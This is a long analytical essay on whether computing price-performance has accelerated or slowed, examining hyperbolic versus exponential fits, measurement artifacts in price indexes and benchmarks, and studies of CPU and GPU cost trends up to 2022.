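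Small values of λ matter because g is proportional to y^(−λ) and y has grown so much. In the invented hyperbolic series, where T fell by about a week each year, λ was −0.029. If y grows by a factor of 10^13, that λ multiplies g by 2.4, while a λ of −0.1 would multiply it by 20.

For the errors, Nagy and colleagues assumed that the covariance between two dates t and t′ is

σ² · exp(−|t − t′|/ρ),

where σ² is the variance and ρ sets how quickly a deviation fades. If ρ were five years, errors five years apart would have a correlation of 0.37, and errors ten years apart a correlation of 0.14. A model without this autocorrelation would count a run of five good machines as five separate signs of a steeper trend. Nagy and colleagues tried three other ways for the correlation to fade and kept the one that fit best.

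They also offer a theoretical reason to expect this family of curves. They suppose that a record-breaking machine depends on many separate advances and appears when the last of them is ready. F(t) is the probability that this has happened by year t. They assume that costs add across independent technologies, whereas probabilities multiply. Only a logarithm turns products into sums, so they set cost equal to −ln F(t). Cost is then 4.6 when F is 1% and 0.01 when F is 99%. If the advances are numerous and independent enough, the date of the last one follows an extreme value distribution, which gives the formula above.

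In this derivation, a negative λ means the last advance must occur by a certain date. Cost reaches zero on that date because nothing remains uncertain. It is hard to see why technology should have such a deadline, so the derivation adds little support for a hyperbola beyond what the data provide.

### What the test rejected

λ was below zero in all six series, and in each case the difference from zero was statistically significant. T therefore shrank in every fitted curve. Each curve also has an end date, but Nagy and colleagues found the uncertainties "much too large to enable any meaningful timing" of these singularities.

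A hyperbolic trend must break down before its end date, so these dates are not forecasts of infinite performance. Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011), in *The singularity as a phase transition*, give the example of a 1960 paper in which Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and calculated an end date of Friday, November 13, 2026. By 2011 population growth was already falling away from the hyperbola, mostly because fertility rates had dropped.

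Nagy and colleagues next compared the hyperbola with three other shapes: a simple exponential, a double exponential and a piecewise exponential with one break at whatever date fit best. A more flexible curve has an advantage in such a contest, because it can bend to follow noise. To offset this, they used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = ln(n) · k − 2 ln L,

where n is the number of data points, k is the number of free parameters and L is the likelihood, the probability density of the data under the fitted model. A lower score is better. In a series of 30 points, each extra parameter adds 3.4 to the score, so it has to raise ln L by at least 1.7 to be worth including.

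The exponential has four parameters, including two that describe the errors. The hyperbola and the double exponential have five, and the piecewise exponential has six. Despite the larger penalty for its extra parameter, the piecewise exponential scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, all except bandwidth. The hyperbola scored better than the double exponential in four. But the differences were small, and Nagy and colleagues concluded that they could not rank the three accelerating shapes.

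A likelihood ratio test offers a second way to reject the simple exponential. The test statistic is twice the gain in ln L from the more complex model, and the p-value is how often chance alone would produce a gain at least that large. With two extra parameters, the usual 5% threshold is a gain of 3.0 in ln L. The piecewise exponential exceeded this threshold in all six series. Its p-values are somewhat too small, because the standard calculation assumes that the break date was chosen without using the data. The test of λ avoids this problem because it involves no break date.

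Nagy and colleagues still doubt that the piecewise exponential would predict well, because a trend that has changed once could change again. That is a good reason to distrust the model's forecasts, but it doesn't make the model a worse description of the past. If T has changed in jumps, forecasts of computing costs are uncertain, and a smooth curve would hide that uncertainty.

### How much depends on the years before 1940?

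Nagy and colleagues fitted each series over its full length, so a slow start and an acceleration within the electronic era both push λ below zero. AI Impacts gives figures that help to separate the two, taken from Muehlhauser and Rieber's extension of the Koh and Magee series. In the extended series, computing per dollar rose by only 2.4 orders of magnitude in the 48 years before 1940.

| Years | Factors of ten gained | g | T in years |
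|---|---|---|---|
| 1892–1940 | 2.4 | 0.12 | 6.0 |
| 1940–2000 | 10.7 | 0.41 | 1.7 |
| 2000–2014 | 3.5 | 0.58 | 1.2 |

T fell by more than four years between the first two periods and by half a year between the second and third. For T to have been the same before and after 1940, price-performance would have had to rise by about 8.6 factors of ten in the first period. The highest estimate for the mechanical era, from Kurzweil's formula, is only 4.4 factors of ten between 1900 and 1945. A constant T since the 1890s is therefore untenable, even if the sparse early data are badly wrong.

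Errors in the early data matter more for choosing among accelerating shapes. If Nordhaus is right that costs barely fell before 1945, the Koh and Magee series overstates early progress. Correcting it would strengthen the case against a constant doubling time, but it would also make the change around 1940 more abrupt, which would favor a break over a smooth curve.

Another way to check the result is to model the errors differently. Nagy and colleagues assume that a deviation from the trend eventually fades. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, instead treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which cost falls at a constant average rate and each year brings a random shock with a permanent effect. On average, this model forecast the costs of 53 technologies better than a fixed trend line did, especially over short horizons. It makes acceleration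 harder to detect, because a random walk with constant drift can look like a curve.

Could that explain the table? If s is the typical size of a yearly shock to the logarithm, the standard error of the difference in g between the first two periods is

s · √(1/48 + 1/60) = 0.19s.

The actual difference is 0.30. For that to lie within two standard errors, s would have to be about 0.76, so a typical shock would multiply or divide price-performance by 2.1 in one year. That seems implausibly large. The later rise in g, from 0.41 to 0.58, would lie within two standard errors if s were only 0.28, which corresponds to a factor of 1.3. One unusually good machine could produce a shock of that size. If good years tend to follow good years, even smaller shocks would be enough.

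The evidence for a change around 1940 is strong under either model of the errors, but the evidence for a further change by 2014 is weak. Nagy and colleagues did not report a test on the years since 1945 alone, which would address more directly whether computing is accelerating now.

### Curves that fit the past

Nagy and colleagues warn that fits to past data are unreliable guides to the future. Their fitted curves nearly coincide over the years with data but diverge widely afterward. As a rough illustration, the totals in the first two rows of the table determine the constants of each shape, which then gives a forecast for 2000 to 2014.

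| Shape | Forecast gain, 2000–2014, in factors of ten |
|---|---|
| Constant T since 1892 | 1.7 |
| Constant T since 1940 | 2.5 |
| Double exponential | 5.4 |
| Hyperbolic | Infinite by about 2006 |
| Actual gain | 3.5 |

The hyperbola fails completely because, to match both the slow progress before 1940 and the fast progress afterward, its T has to fall so steeply that it reaches zero within a few years of 2000. The double exponential overshoots by nearly a factor of 100. A single break in 1940 comes closest, but it undershoots by a factor of ten.

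This exercise is much cruder than a proper fit. Nagy and colleagues' hyperbola is fitted to every record, so it can miss these totals and have a later end date. The final figure is also uncertain, because AI Impacts notes that the extended series seems to include only ordinary processors and to drop sharply in its last few years. But the exercise shows why a significantly negative λ is weak evidence for a hyperbola, since one sudden change of slope is enough to produce it.

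Storage gives another reason for caution about acceleration. Nagy and colleagues found that the doubling time for information stored per dollar shrank up to 2004. Rieber reports in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* that the price of hard drive capacity rose for a while after floods in Thailand destroyed factories in October 2011, then stayed comparatively flat. Hard drives fall under one of the four storage technologies in the original data. However much the floods contributed, the acceleration in storage per dollar did not last a decade past 2004.

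### What a series of record-holders does to the slope

A frontier series has one clear advantage over Nordhaus's regression. It includes only record-setting machines, so it cannot be affected by the disappearance of poor machines from the market, which may have inflated the 1985 jump in his results.

The drawback is that the best of many machines tends to be further above average than the best of a few. Historians have more computers to choose from for 1990 than calculators for 1900, so the frontier could rise further above the typical machine simply because the sample grew. The effect is probably small. With normally distributed scatter, the expected best of five machines is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected best of fifty is 2.25 above it. If one standard deviation is a factor of 2.7 in price-performance, which is a generous assumption, growth from five machines to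 fifty would raise the frontier about threefold. Over 50 years, that would add 0.02 to g, far less than the 0.30 by which g rose around 1940.

Mistakes are a more serious concern. If a historian overrates a machine, it enters the series as a record and displaces later machines that were really better. Overrating a machine near the start flattens the early slope, and overrating one near the end steepens the late slope. Both make the trend look more superexponential, while a mistake in the middle has the opposite effect. Koh and Magee's table contained incorrect data for one machine near the end, an Alpha Server from 2001. Magee confirmed the error, and Nagy and colleagues left the machine out.

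### Steady rates in 28 technologies

Magee himself thinks the long-run evidence supports constant rates. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, examined 28 technological domains, each defined by a function and the body of knowledge used to perform it. They found a close fit between time and the logarithm of performance in all 28. The rates of improvement range from 3% to 65% a year, according to Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, hold that the rate within each domain is constant "at least to a good approximation", and call this the generalized Moore's law.

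A constant g for computing over the whole century would contradict Nagy and colleagues, who used the same data as Koh and Magee. But a good fit to a straight line is a poor test of whether g is constant. Suppose a series has no noise, and T is 6.0 years for 48 years and 1.7 years for the next 60. A straight line through evenly spaced points on that series has an R² of 0.94, although g more than triples partway through. Koh and Magee's line for computing per dollar has an R² of 0.95, and we would expect a figure that high whether or not there was a break.

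The alternatives that Magee considered also mostly grow more slowly than an exponential. In their study of energy technology, Koh and Magee found that an exponential fit the data much better than a straight line. In *Progress towards a "more useful theory" of Engineering Innovation*, Magee (2008) considered the logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling. Fitted to Moore's original chip data, it gave a ceiling below 10,000, but by 2008 the actual figure was about a billion. These are good arguments against the idea that progress soon levels off, but they don't settle whether g has risen.

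Magee also argues that Moore's 1965 forecast extended a trend that had already run for seven factors of ten. By AI Impacts' figures, about 2.4 of those came in the 48 years before 1940 and the other 4.6 in the next 25 years. The doubling time in those 25 years was therefore about 1.6 years, which is close to the average for the rest of the century but nearly four times as fast as before 1940. So Moore did extend an existing trend, but apparently one that was only about 25 years old.

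The evidence from other technologies is more persuasive over shorter periods. Singh and colleagues rely heavily on Farmer and Lafond, whose series are often only 15 or 20 points long. Farmer and Lafond report several clear breaks in their data, but say the breaks are neither large enough nor common enough to ruin forecasts made with a constant rate. Farmer also coauthored Nagy's 2011 paper, and he and Lafond reconcile the two results in a footnote. They cite Nordhaus and the 2011 test as evidence of superexponential progress in computers over long spans, and suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less.

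## Can the way cost and performance are measured create or hide an acceleration?

Every estimate of g so far uses figures for what a machine cost and how fast it ran. Both figures depend on choices, such as which price to record and which benchmark to run, and some of those choices can make a steady trend look like an acceleration or hide a real one.

### When a measurement error changes the trend

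Suppose the measured cost is m times the true cost c, where m may change over time. The logarithm of measured cost is then ln c + ln m, and the measured rate of decline is

g_measured = −d(ln c)/dt − d(ln m)/dt = g + u,

where u = −d(ln m)/dt is the drift in the measurement. Differentiating again gives

dg_measured/dt = dg/dt + du/dt.

If every cost in a series is twice too high, the error m is constant, its drift u is zero, and the measured rate g is correct. If u is 0.05 every year, a true g of 0.35 is measured as 0.40, and the doubling time T as 1.7 years instead of 2.0, but a constant g still looks constant. Only a change in u over time can make a constant g appear to rise or fall.

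A constant drift can still distort the apparent size of a real acceleration. If the true rate g doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 while the drift u stays at 0.2, the measured rate rises by only half, from 0.4 to 0.6.

Most measurement errors are also limited in size, so they affect the average less over a long record. The average drift over a period is the logarithm of the total change in m, divided by the number of years. An error that halves measured cost adds 0.14 to g when averaged over 5 years, but only 0.014 over 50.

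### Which dollars and which price

When costs are in current dollars, the drift is minus the inflation rate, so steady inflation neither creates nor hides an acceleration. *Information Technology and the U.S. Economy* (Jorgenson 2001) puts US inflation at 4.6% a year from 1974 to 1996 and 2.6% from 1985 to 1996, which implies about 6.6% a year before 1985. Someone who ignored inflation would have seen g rise by 0.04 in the mid-1980s with no change in the technology. Nordhaus's jump of 0.527 at about that date is 13 times as large, and he had already adjusted for inflation.

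The choice between consumer prices and a broader price index usually matters even less, because the two tend to rise at similar rates. Dividing by wages instead gives the hours of work needed to buy a computation and adds the growth rate of real wages to g. If real wages grew by 2% a year for a few decades and then stagnated, g would appear to drop by 0.02.

The choice of price can matter more. If a manufacturer's usual discount grows from nothing to half the list price over five years, list prices understate g by 0.14 during that period. Once the discount stops changing, list prices give the right g again. Changing profit margins can also distort estimates of production costs based on prices. If competition pushes a chip's price from three times its production cost to one and a half times over five years, the price falls faster than the cost by the same 0.14. Rental and purchase prices can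 also diverge, as they have for AI chips.

### Which speed and which machine

Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, was long a fair guide to performance. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) shows that clock speed stalled after 2004, when desktop processors became too hot to run any faster. Intel put several processing cores on each chip instead. Scores on the SPEC benchmarks, a standard set of test programs, kept rising by 29% a year until 2013. Anyone who relied on clock speed after 2004 would have underestimated g by about 0.25.

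Benchmarks can also give different rates of improvement. In *Measuring Moore's Law*, Flamm (2021) reports that Intel's desktop processors improved by 17% a year from 2005 to 2012 on SPEC's integer programs and by 25% on its floating-point programs, which do more arithmetic with fractions. A series that switched from the first set to the second halfway through would show g rising by 0.06. This is the main danger in chaining benchmarks, as Nordhaus did, because linking benchmarks with different slopes changes g permanently.

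A series can also follow either the best machine or the average purchase. If buyers are always two years behind the best machine, both series have the same g. If the lag grows from two years to three over a decade, the average purchase improves a tenth more slowly than the best machine. A similar lag may be growing in chips. In 2018 the contract manufacturer GlobalFoundries gave up on its next generation of technology, and Flamm reports that the company expected two-thirds of the contract market to be using older generations in 2022.

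### Fewer bits per number

Computers store each number in a fixed number of binary digits, or bits. A chip can often do twice as many operations a second on 16-bit numbers as on 32-bit numbers, and twice as many again on 8-bit numbers, with some loss of precision at each step. Manufacturers may quote peak speed for whichever format their customers use.

Suppose price-performance doubles every two years in any one number format. For the first six years, the quoted speeds are for 32-bit numbers. They shift gradually to 16-bit numbers over the next three years, and to 8-bit numbers over the three after that. Each shift by itself doubles the quoted speed, so it adds 0.693/3, or 0.231, to g while it lasts.

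| Years | Format of the quoted speed | Measured g | Measured T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 32-bit | 0.347 | 2.0 years |
| 6–12 | Shifting to 16-bit, then 8-bit | 0.578 | 1.2 years |
| 12–18 | 8-bit | 0.347 | 2.0 years |

T stays constant in any fixed format, but an analyst in year 12 who compared the last six years with the six before would conclude that it had shrunk by 40%. In year 18, the same comparison would show that T had lengthened by two-thirds.

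If a program gives equally good answers with 8-bit numbers, the cost of running it really has fallen an extra fourfold. That is still a one-off gain, because there are only five halvings between 32 bits and one. If each halving doubles speed, shorter formats can multiply it by at most 32. Spread over fifty years, that would add 0.07 to g. Over ten years, it would add 0.35, enough to cut T from two years to one.

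Gray's measure in *What Next?*, operations per second times bits per operation, would show no gain from shorter number formats. It therefore understates the improvement when the extra precision was never needed.

### Indexes for a product that keeps improving

A matched-model index is one of the two main types of quality-adjusted price index that economists use. It follows the price of each model from one period to the next and averages the changes. Since a model's performance is fixed, changes in its price don't reflect changes in performance.

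A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate how price depends on quality. In the version that Byrne and colleagues use, with P for a chip's price and S for its benchmark score,

ln P = α + β · ln S + δ · D + ε,

where D is 0 in one year and 1 in the next, and ε is random error. The coefficient β measures how steeply price rises with speed. The coefficient δ is the change in the logarithm of price at constant speed, so −δ is this index's estimate of g.

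The results for early computers were fairly uniform. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index* lists five studies of quality-adjusted prices, covering periods between 1951 and 1988. Prices fell by 21% to 27% a year in the three studies of mainframes, and by 28% and 30% a year in the two of personal computers. In logarithms, g was between 0.24 and 0.36.

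### The faster fall after 1995

In a talk published by the National Academies, Jorgenson said that computer prices fell by a steady 15% a year until 1995, when the rate of decline doubled. Chip prices had begun to fall faster slightly earlier. His 2001 paper reports that the decline in microprocessor prices "leapt to more than 90 percent per year" in 1994 and 1995. This appears to be a logarithmic rate, like his others. If so, prices fell by about 60% a year in ordinary terms, and T was about nine months.

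The US Producer Price Index exaggerates the acceleration in the fall of semiconductor prices. It adopted a matched-model index for semiconductors only in 1997, and statisticians did not revise the earlier figures, which did not properly adjust for quality. Measured prices therefore fall faster from 1997 partly because the method changed. Jorgenson used separate constant-quality indexes for the earlier years and still found an acceleration.

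He attributed it to a shorter product cycle. Each new generation of chip technology shrinks the smallest features by 30%, which halves the area of a transistor. If processing a given area of silicon still costs about the same, the cost of a transistor halves too, so its T is the time between generations. Byrne and colleagues calculate that Intel introduced a new generation every 2.9 years up to 1994 and every 1.9 years for the next two decades.

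That was a real and lasting acceleration, but too small to explain how much faster prices fell. Going from three years to two raises g by 0.12. At constant quality, microprocessor prices fell by about 30% a year from 1988 to 1994 and 63% a year from 1994 to 2001, a rise in g of 0.64. Better chip designs, with more fast memory close to the processor, probably account for much of the rest. In memory chips, most of the extra decline came from shrinking profit margins.

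The dates are also uncertain. The semiconductor industry's technology plan first dated the switch to a two-year cycle to 1995, then revised the date to 1998. The later date would place the switch after prices had started falling faster. Flamm finds the case for the mid-1990s more persuasive.

The extra decline didn't last. Microprocessor prices fell by about 40% a year from 2001 to 2004, although new generations were still arriving every two years. Prices fell more slowly because Intel's profit margin was recovering from the technology slump of 2001.

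### Did chip prices stop falling?

The official index fell 48% a year in 2000–2004, 26% a year in 2004–2009 and 6% a year in 2009–2013. These rates correspond to a T of 1.1, 2.3 and 11 years. Byrne and colleagues argue that most of this slowdown was an artifact of how Intel set its list prices.

In 2000 and 2001, Intel cut the list price of every new desktop processor within a year of its launch. It did so for about 60% of models launched between 2004 and 2009, and about 20% of those launched between 2010 and 2012. If Intel launched a chip for $300 every two years, each twice as fast as the last, and never changed any chip's price, a matched-model index would show no decline, even though $300 would buy twice as much speed every two years. If Intel instead cut the old chip's price to $150 whenever a new one appeared, the index would correctly show the price of a given speed halving every two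 years.

It is not clear why Intel's list prices stopped changing. Intel may have given large customers secret discounts that grew as a chip aged, or it may have charged the full price even for old chips, in which case few people would have bought them. In both cases, prices from soon after a chip's launch are the most reliable. Byrne and colleagues therefore prefer a hedonic index based on SPEC scores and each chip's list prices in its first four quarters. The table shows the yearly fall in price in their main indexes.

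| Index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonic, SPEC scores, first four quarters | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| Hedonic, SPEC scores, all prices | 40% | 42% | 27% |
| Hedonic, technical features, first four quarters | 41% | 18% | 14% |
| Official index | 48% | 26% | 6% |

The top row shows no slowdown. Official statisticians accepted at least part of the diagnosis. *A New Approach for Quality Adjusting PPI Microprocessors* (Sawyer and So, 2017) attributes the slowdown in the index to a change in a major producer's pricing, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics switched to hedonic estimates for desktop processors in January 2018. The problem has persisted. *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024) finds that microprocessor prices still change mostly when one product replaces another.

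Flamm thinks the slowdown was real. His own hedonic index uses technical features of Intel's chips, such as clock speed, number of cores and power consumption, instead of benchmark scores. He also built an index from the prices online shops actually charged.

| Period | Flamm, list prices | Flamm, retail prices | Official index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 1998–Dec. 2001 | 71.5% | – | 56.8% |
| Dec. 2001–April 2004 | 49.6% | 40.2% | 47.1% |
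| April 2004–Jan. 2006 | 9.6% | 4.6% | 25.2% |
| Jan. 2006–Jan. 2009 | 35.4% | 19.9% | 29.0% |
| Jan. 2009–Nov. 2010 | 13.3% | 15.9% | 10.7% |
| Nov. 2010–July 2014 | 3.5% | – | 4.2% |

If Intel's list prices had stopped tracking actual prices, retail prices should have diverged from them. Flamm looked for this in 163 processor models sold between 2000 and 2010 and found no change in the relationship between list and retail prices after 2006. But his retail data stop in 2010, just as price cuts were becoming rare, and they are little guide to what Dell or Hewlett-Packard paid.

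He also objects to using a benchmark score as the only measure of quality. Features that affect a chip's production cost can affect its price independently of its speed, and leaving them out of the regression can bias δ. In a simulation where the true price fall was $10, a regression on speed alone estimated a fall of $75. Flamm reports that when Sawyer and So added technical features to the benchmark scores, statistical tests supported including them, and the estimated price declines became much smaller.

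### Comparing the two indexes

Flamm's index has a weakness similar to the flaw in the official one. His regression compares prices in adjacent months and gives each chip architecture its own price level. When a faster architecture appears at the old price, the regression attributes the gain to the architecture instead of counting it as a fall in price. The index then falls mainly when Intel cuts prices on existing architectures, which it had largely stopped doing by 2010. This helps explain why his hedonic and matched-model indexes stay close together. A decline of 3.5% a year is hard to believe for chips that were getting at least 17% faster each year while their launch prices drifted down.

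The index that Byrne and colleagues prefer has the opposite problem, at least as a measure of price-performance. In their regressions, β was about 1 between 2000 and 2003, so a chip twice as fast cost about twice as much. From 2007 to 2012, β was about 2.6, so a chip twice as fast cost about six times as much. The same gain in speed therefore counted for far more in the later years. That may be right for a buyer who needs one fast processor, but someone who can spread the work over several cheap ones cares about speed per dollar. Compared with speed per dollar, the index overstated progress by more in the later years, which could have hidden a slowdown.

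It also depends heavily on one year. The estimated g was 1.03 for 2010–2011, a fall of 64%, but only 0.45 the next year and 0.25 the year after.

The same paper's data give a rough estimate of speed per dollar. The average list price of newly launched chips fell by 11% a year between 2000 and 2013, with no sign of slowing near the end. Average benchmark performance rose by 41% a year up to 2004 and by 29% a year after that. Adding the logarithmic rates of price decline and performance growth gives a g of 0.46 and then 0.37, before adjusting for inflation, so the doubling time T lengthened from about 1.5 years to 1.9. With Flamm's lower figures for performance growth after 2005, T lengthened to between 2.0 and 2.5 years. Improvement in processor price-performance did slow, but the official index shows a much larger slowdown than these estimates do.

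Prices of other chips also suggest a slowdown. Flamm gives five price indexes for memory chips from the central banks of South Korea and Japan. They fell by 27% to 38% a year from 2005 to 2011, but over the next five years none fell by more than 14% a year and one rose slightly. Intel's pricing habits can't explain this slowdown, though memory prices swing widely with supply and demand. Computer prices are also hard to reconcile with an unbroken fall in processor prices. Newswise's *New Study Suggests That Rapid Innovation in Semiconductors Provides Hope* quotes Byrne and colleagues asking why computers had not become cheaper as quickly as the processors inside them. They suspect that the official computer index has errors of its own.

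Production costs would be a more direct guide to the technology, but Intel has published conflicting histories of them. A slide from 2012 shows a marked slowdown, with the cost of a transistor falling by about 30% a year between 2001 and 2007 and by 18% a year between 2007 and 2012. A slide from 2015 shows a slight acceleration, with the cost falling by 12% to 18% a year between 2001 and 2012 and by 19% a year between 2012 and 2014. Flamm's likely explanation for the difference is that Intel had stopped counting the transistors on actual chips and started using a theoretical density, which ignores the space that wiring takes up.

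## Did the decline slow between 2000 and 2022?

The processor price indexes of Byrne and colleagues and of Flamm end in 2013 and 2014. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) followed processors to 2022 and found that the doubling time, T, lengthened from about 1.5 years in 2000–2005 to about 21 years after 2015. Progress in processors did slow, but the 21-year estimate is not robust, and graphics chips (GPUs) slowed much less. The data end before purchases of AI chips began to surge in 2023, so these results don't describe the current trend.

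### Processors from 2000 to 2022

Coyle and Hampton matched SPEC benchmark scores to processor prices from three websites and converted the prices to 2021 dollars. They kept Nordhaus's assumptions about interest, depreciation and hours of use and, like him, fitted a spline. Its slope could change in 2005, soon after clock speeds stalled, and in 2015, which spaced the breaks about evenly. *The cost of computing and the productivity puzzle* (Hampton, 2023) lists a version published in *Telecommunications Policy* as *21st century progress in computing*. The detailed rates below are from the July 2023 working paper.

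SPEC scores both its integer and its floating-point programs in two ways. A speed score measures how fast a machine finishes one task. A rate score measures how many tasks it completes in a given time, so extra processing cores raise the rate score more than the speed score.

Coyle and Hampton report annual changes in the base-10 logarithm of cost, multiplied by 100, but label them as percentages. Their "9%" for 2005–2015 means that cost fell 19% a year. The table converts their rates to doubling times, with 95% confidence intervals for the average.

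| Benchmark | T, 2000–2005 | T, 2005–2015 | T, 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer, rate | 1.2 years | 2.8 years | 5.9 years |
| Integer, speed | 2.7 years | 4.8 years | 12.5 years |
| Floating-point, rate | 1.2 years | 2.9 years | 7.2 years |
| Floating-point, speed | 1.9 years | 3.6 years | None (cost rose 15% a year) |
| From the average rate of decline | 1.5 years (1.4–1.8) | 3.4 years (3.0–3.7) | 21 years (12–93) |

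Progress slowed at both dates on every benchmark, although neither change is statistically significant for integer speed. The 21-year figure depends mostly on floating-point speed. The other three benchmarks average out to a T of 7.7 years after 2015.

Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and the pandemic chip shortages may have pushed up the cost of floating-point speed. But processors still became about 14% faster each year on this benchmark, so prices would have had to rise by about 31% a year, or nearly sevenfold in seven years, to account for the increase. A shift in the sample toward expensive servers seems a more likely explanation. Coyle and Hampton price a machine with several processors by multiplying the price of one, which they say probably overstates the cost. A second processor may also add little speed on a single task.

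Prices also account for the slowdown in price-performance growth after 2005 on the integer rate benchmark. Performance growth rose from 32% a year to 42%, so prices must have gone from falling by about 26% a year to rising by about 10%. But the list prices of new desktop processors that Byrne and colleagues tracked were still falling in 2013. This again suggests that the mix of machines changed, particularly since Coyle and Hampton found prices for only 299 of the 7,921 observations in their performance data.

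The confidence intervals for the average are also too narrow. Their width is what we would expect if the four benchmarks were independent, but they test many of the same processors. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the interval for 2015–2022 would start at a T of about nine years and extend far enough to include no progress at all.

### Moving the breaks

Coyle and Hampton also tried breaks in 2006, 2013 and 2017, which they chose to give each period a similar share of the data. With these breaks, the average T was 2.0 years up to 2006 and 2.4 years from 2006 to 2013. From 2013 to 2017 cost rose slightly, though the interval is also consistent with no change, and from 2017 to 2022 T was 4.7 years.

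The cost falls about a hundredfold in total under either set of breaks, but the timing is very different. Moving the first break by one year and adding another break nearly eliminates the slowdown of the mid-2000s. The change in 2006 is not significant at the 5% level on any benchmark. This fits the paper's abstract, which dates the slowdown to the mid-2010s "but not earlier", better than the main results do.

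The version with three breaks also fits better. Judging by the R² values, it has the lower Bayesian information criterion on three of the four benchmarks, even after the penalty for its extra parameter. That calculation exaggerates the advantage because it treats the observations as independent, but there is still little reason to prefer the version that gives 21 years.

The recovery after 2017 is less certain, because SPEC introduced a new version of its benchmarks that year. Coyle and Hampton linked the versions through a single Cisco server, which scored 83 on the old integer speed test and 9.86 on the new one. SPEC says no formula converts scores between its 2000 and 2006 versions. A 25% error in the 2017 link, spread over seven years, would change the yearly fall in the base-10 logarithm of cost by 0.014, which equals the average decline Coyle and Hampton found for 2015–2022.

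### Why estimates for graphics chips differ

In 2022 Epoch AI compiled release prices and peak 32-bit performance for 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and fitted one constant trend with a T of 2.46 years. For the 26 models that researchers commonly used for machine learning, T was 2.07 years, but the interval of 1.5 to 3.1 years easily includes 2.46. Epoch AI attributes part of the difference to laboratories choosing better GPUs over time, which would shorten T even if the chips themselves improved no faster.

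Coyle and Hampton fitted a spline to the same 470 chips and found that the logarithm of cost fell by 0.142 a year before 2015 and by 0.081 a year after. Their equation for GPUs doesn't give the base of the logarithm, but Epoch AI's result makes clear that it is 10. Epoch AI's constant trend is 0.122 orders of magnitude a year, which lies between the two slopes in base 10. If the logarithms were natural, the slopes would equal 0.062 and 0.035 orders of magnitude a year, and a single line through the data could hardly be twice as steep as the steeper part. T therefore lengthened from 2.1 years to 3.7, and Epoch AI's 2.46 years is an average over a period in which progress slowed.

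AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* (2017) looked for the cheapest computing available, which came from GPUs. It took peak performance and launch prices from Wikipedia, and benchmark scores and prices at the time from archived pages of the website Passmark. Price-performance rose tenfold every 10 to 16 years, with no sign of slowing between 2011 and 2017.

A follow-up, AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), compared number formats and used the prices shops were charging. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covered a longer period but only Nvidia's data-center chips, using launch prices in current dollars.

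| Study | Years | GPUs and number format | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coyle and Hampton | 2006–2015 | All, 32-bit | 2.1 years (1.9–2.4) |
| Coyle and Hampton | 2015–2022 | All, 32-bit | 3.7 years (2.7–6.0) |
| Epoch AI | 2006–2021 | All, 32-bit | 2.5 years (2.2–2.7) |
| Epoch AI | 2006–2021 | Best value each month, 32-bit | 3.0 years (2.5–3.5) |
| AI Impacts | 2011–2017 | Cheapest, mostly 32-bit | 3.0–4.8 years |
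| AI Impacts | 2011–2020 | Cheapest, 32-bit | 5.1 years |
| AI Impacts | 2015–2020 | Cheapest, 16-bit | 3.0 years |
| AI Impacts | 2015–2020 | Cheapest, 16-bit multiply-and-add | 1.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | Nvidia data-center, 32-bit | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | Nvidia data-center, 16-bit | 2.0 years |

Much of the gap between Epoch AI and AI Impacts comes from which chips they count. When Epoch AI kept only the best-value GPU of each month, T rose from 2.46 to 2.95 years, close to the fast end of AI Impacts' range. The best chips therefore improved more slowly than the average chip, perhaps because poor ones disappeared from the market.

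The starting date matters less than the choice of prices. In AI Impacts' follow-up, the launch prices of the cheapest GPUs imply a tenfold improvement every 12.5 years since 2007, or every 13.5 years since 2011. Using shop prices instead lengthens this to 17 years. Demand from cryptocurrency miners raised shop prices in 2017, but this explains little of the slow trend, because shop prices up to 2016 already gave a figure of 16 years.

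The number format makes the largest difference. In 2017 Nvidia began adding tensor cores, units that perform many multiplications and additions at once, to its data-center chips. AI Impacts estimated that some GPUs with tensor cores gained about half an order of magnitude, or threefold, on combined multiply-and-add operations. Spread over five years, that gain adds 0.1 to the yearly rise in the base-10 logarithm of price-performance, which accounts for the whole difference between a tenfold improvement every ten years and one every five. AI Impacts suggests that the faster progress at 16 bits may be a "catching up" effect, as designers gave more of each chip to that format.

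Studies that cover all GPUs in a class at 32 bits agree closely over the long run. Baily and colleagues examined a wide range of GPUs, left out tensor cores and found that the price of 32-bit performance fell by about 24% a year. That is equivalent to a 32% annual rise in performance per dollar, almost the same as the 31% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, although the latter contrast their findings with Baily's. Both rates give a doubling time, T, of about 2.5 years. The agreement is partly luck, because performance and prices both rose much faster among the data-center chips.

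None of these long-run averages rules out a slowdown partway through. Grace (2017), in *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow*, compared AI Impacts' result with the previous few decades, when computing became ten times cheaper about every four years. By 2017 the same drop took about twelve years, so T had tripled from 1.2 years to 3.6. She warned that the sources used different measures and contained many errors. She also noticed that recent prices were often far below the old trend, which is odd if progress had only slowed, and wondered whether growth had been faster in between. A move from ordinary processors to cheaper GPUs could have produced such a gain, which would not appear in either trend.

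### How the mix of chips affects the trend

Suppose an index averages the logarithms of the costs of processors and GPUs, with w as the weight on GPUs. Let c_P and c_G be the two costs, and g_P and g_G their rates of decline. The rate of decline of the index is

g = (1 − w) · g_P + w · g_G + (dw/dt) · ln(c_P/c_G).

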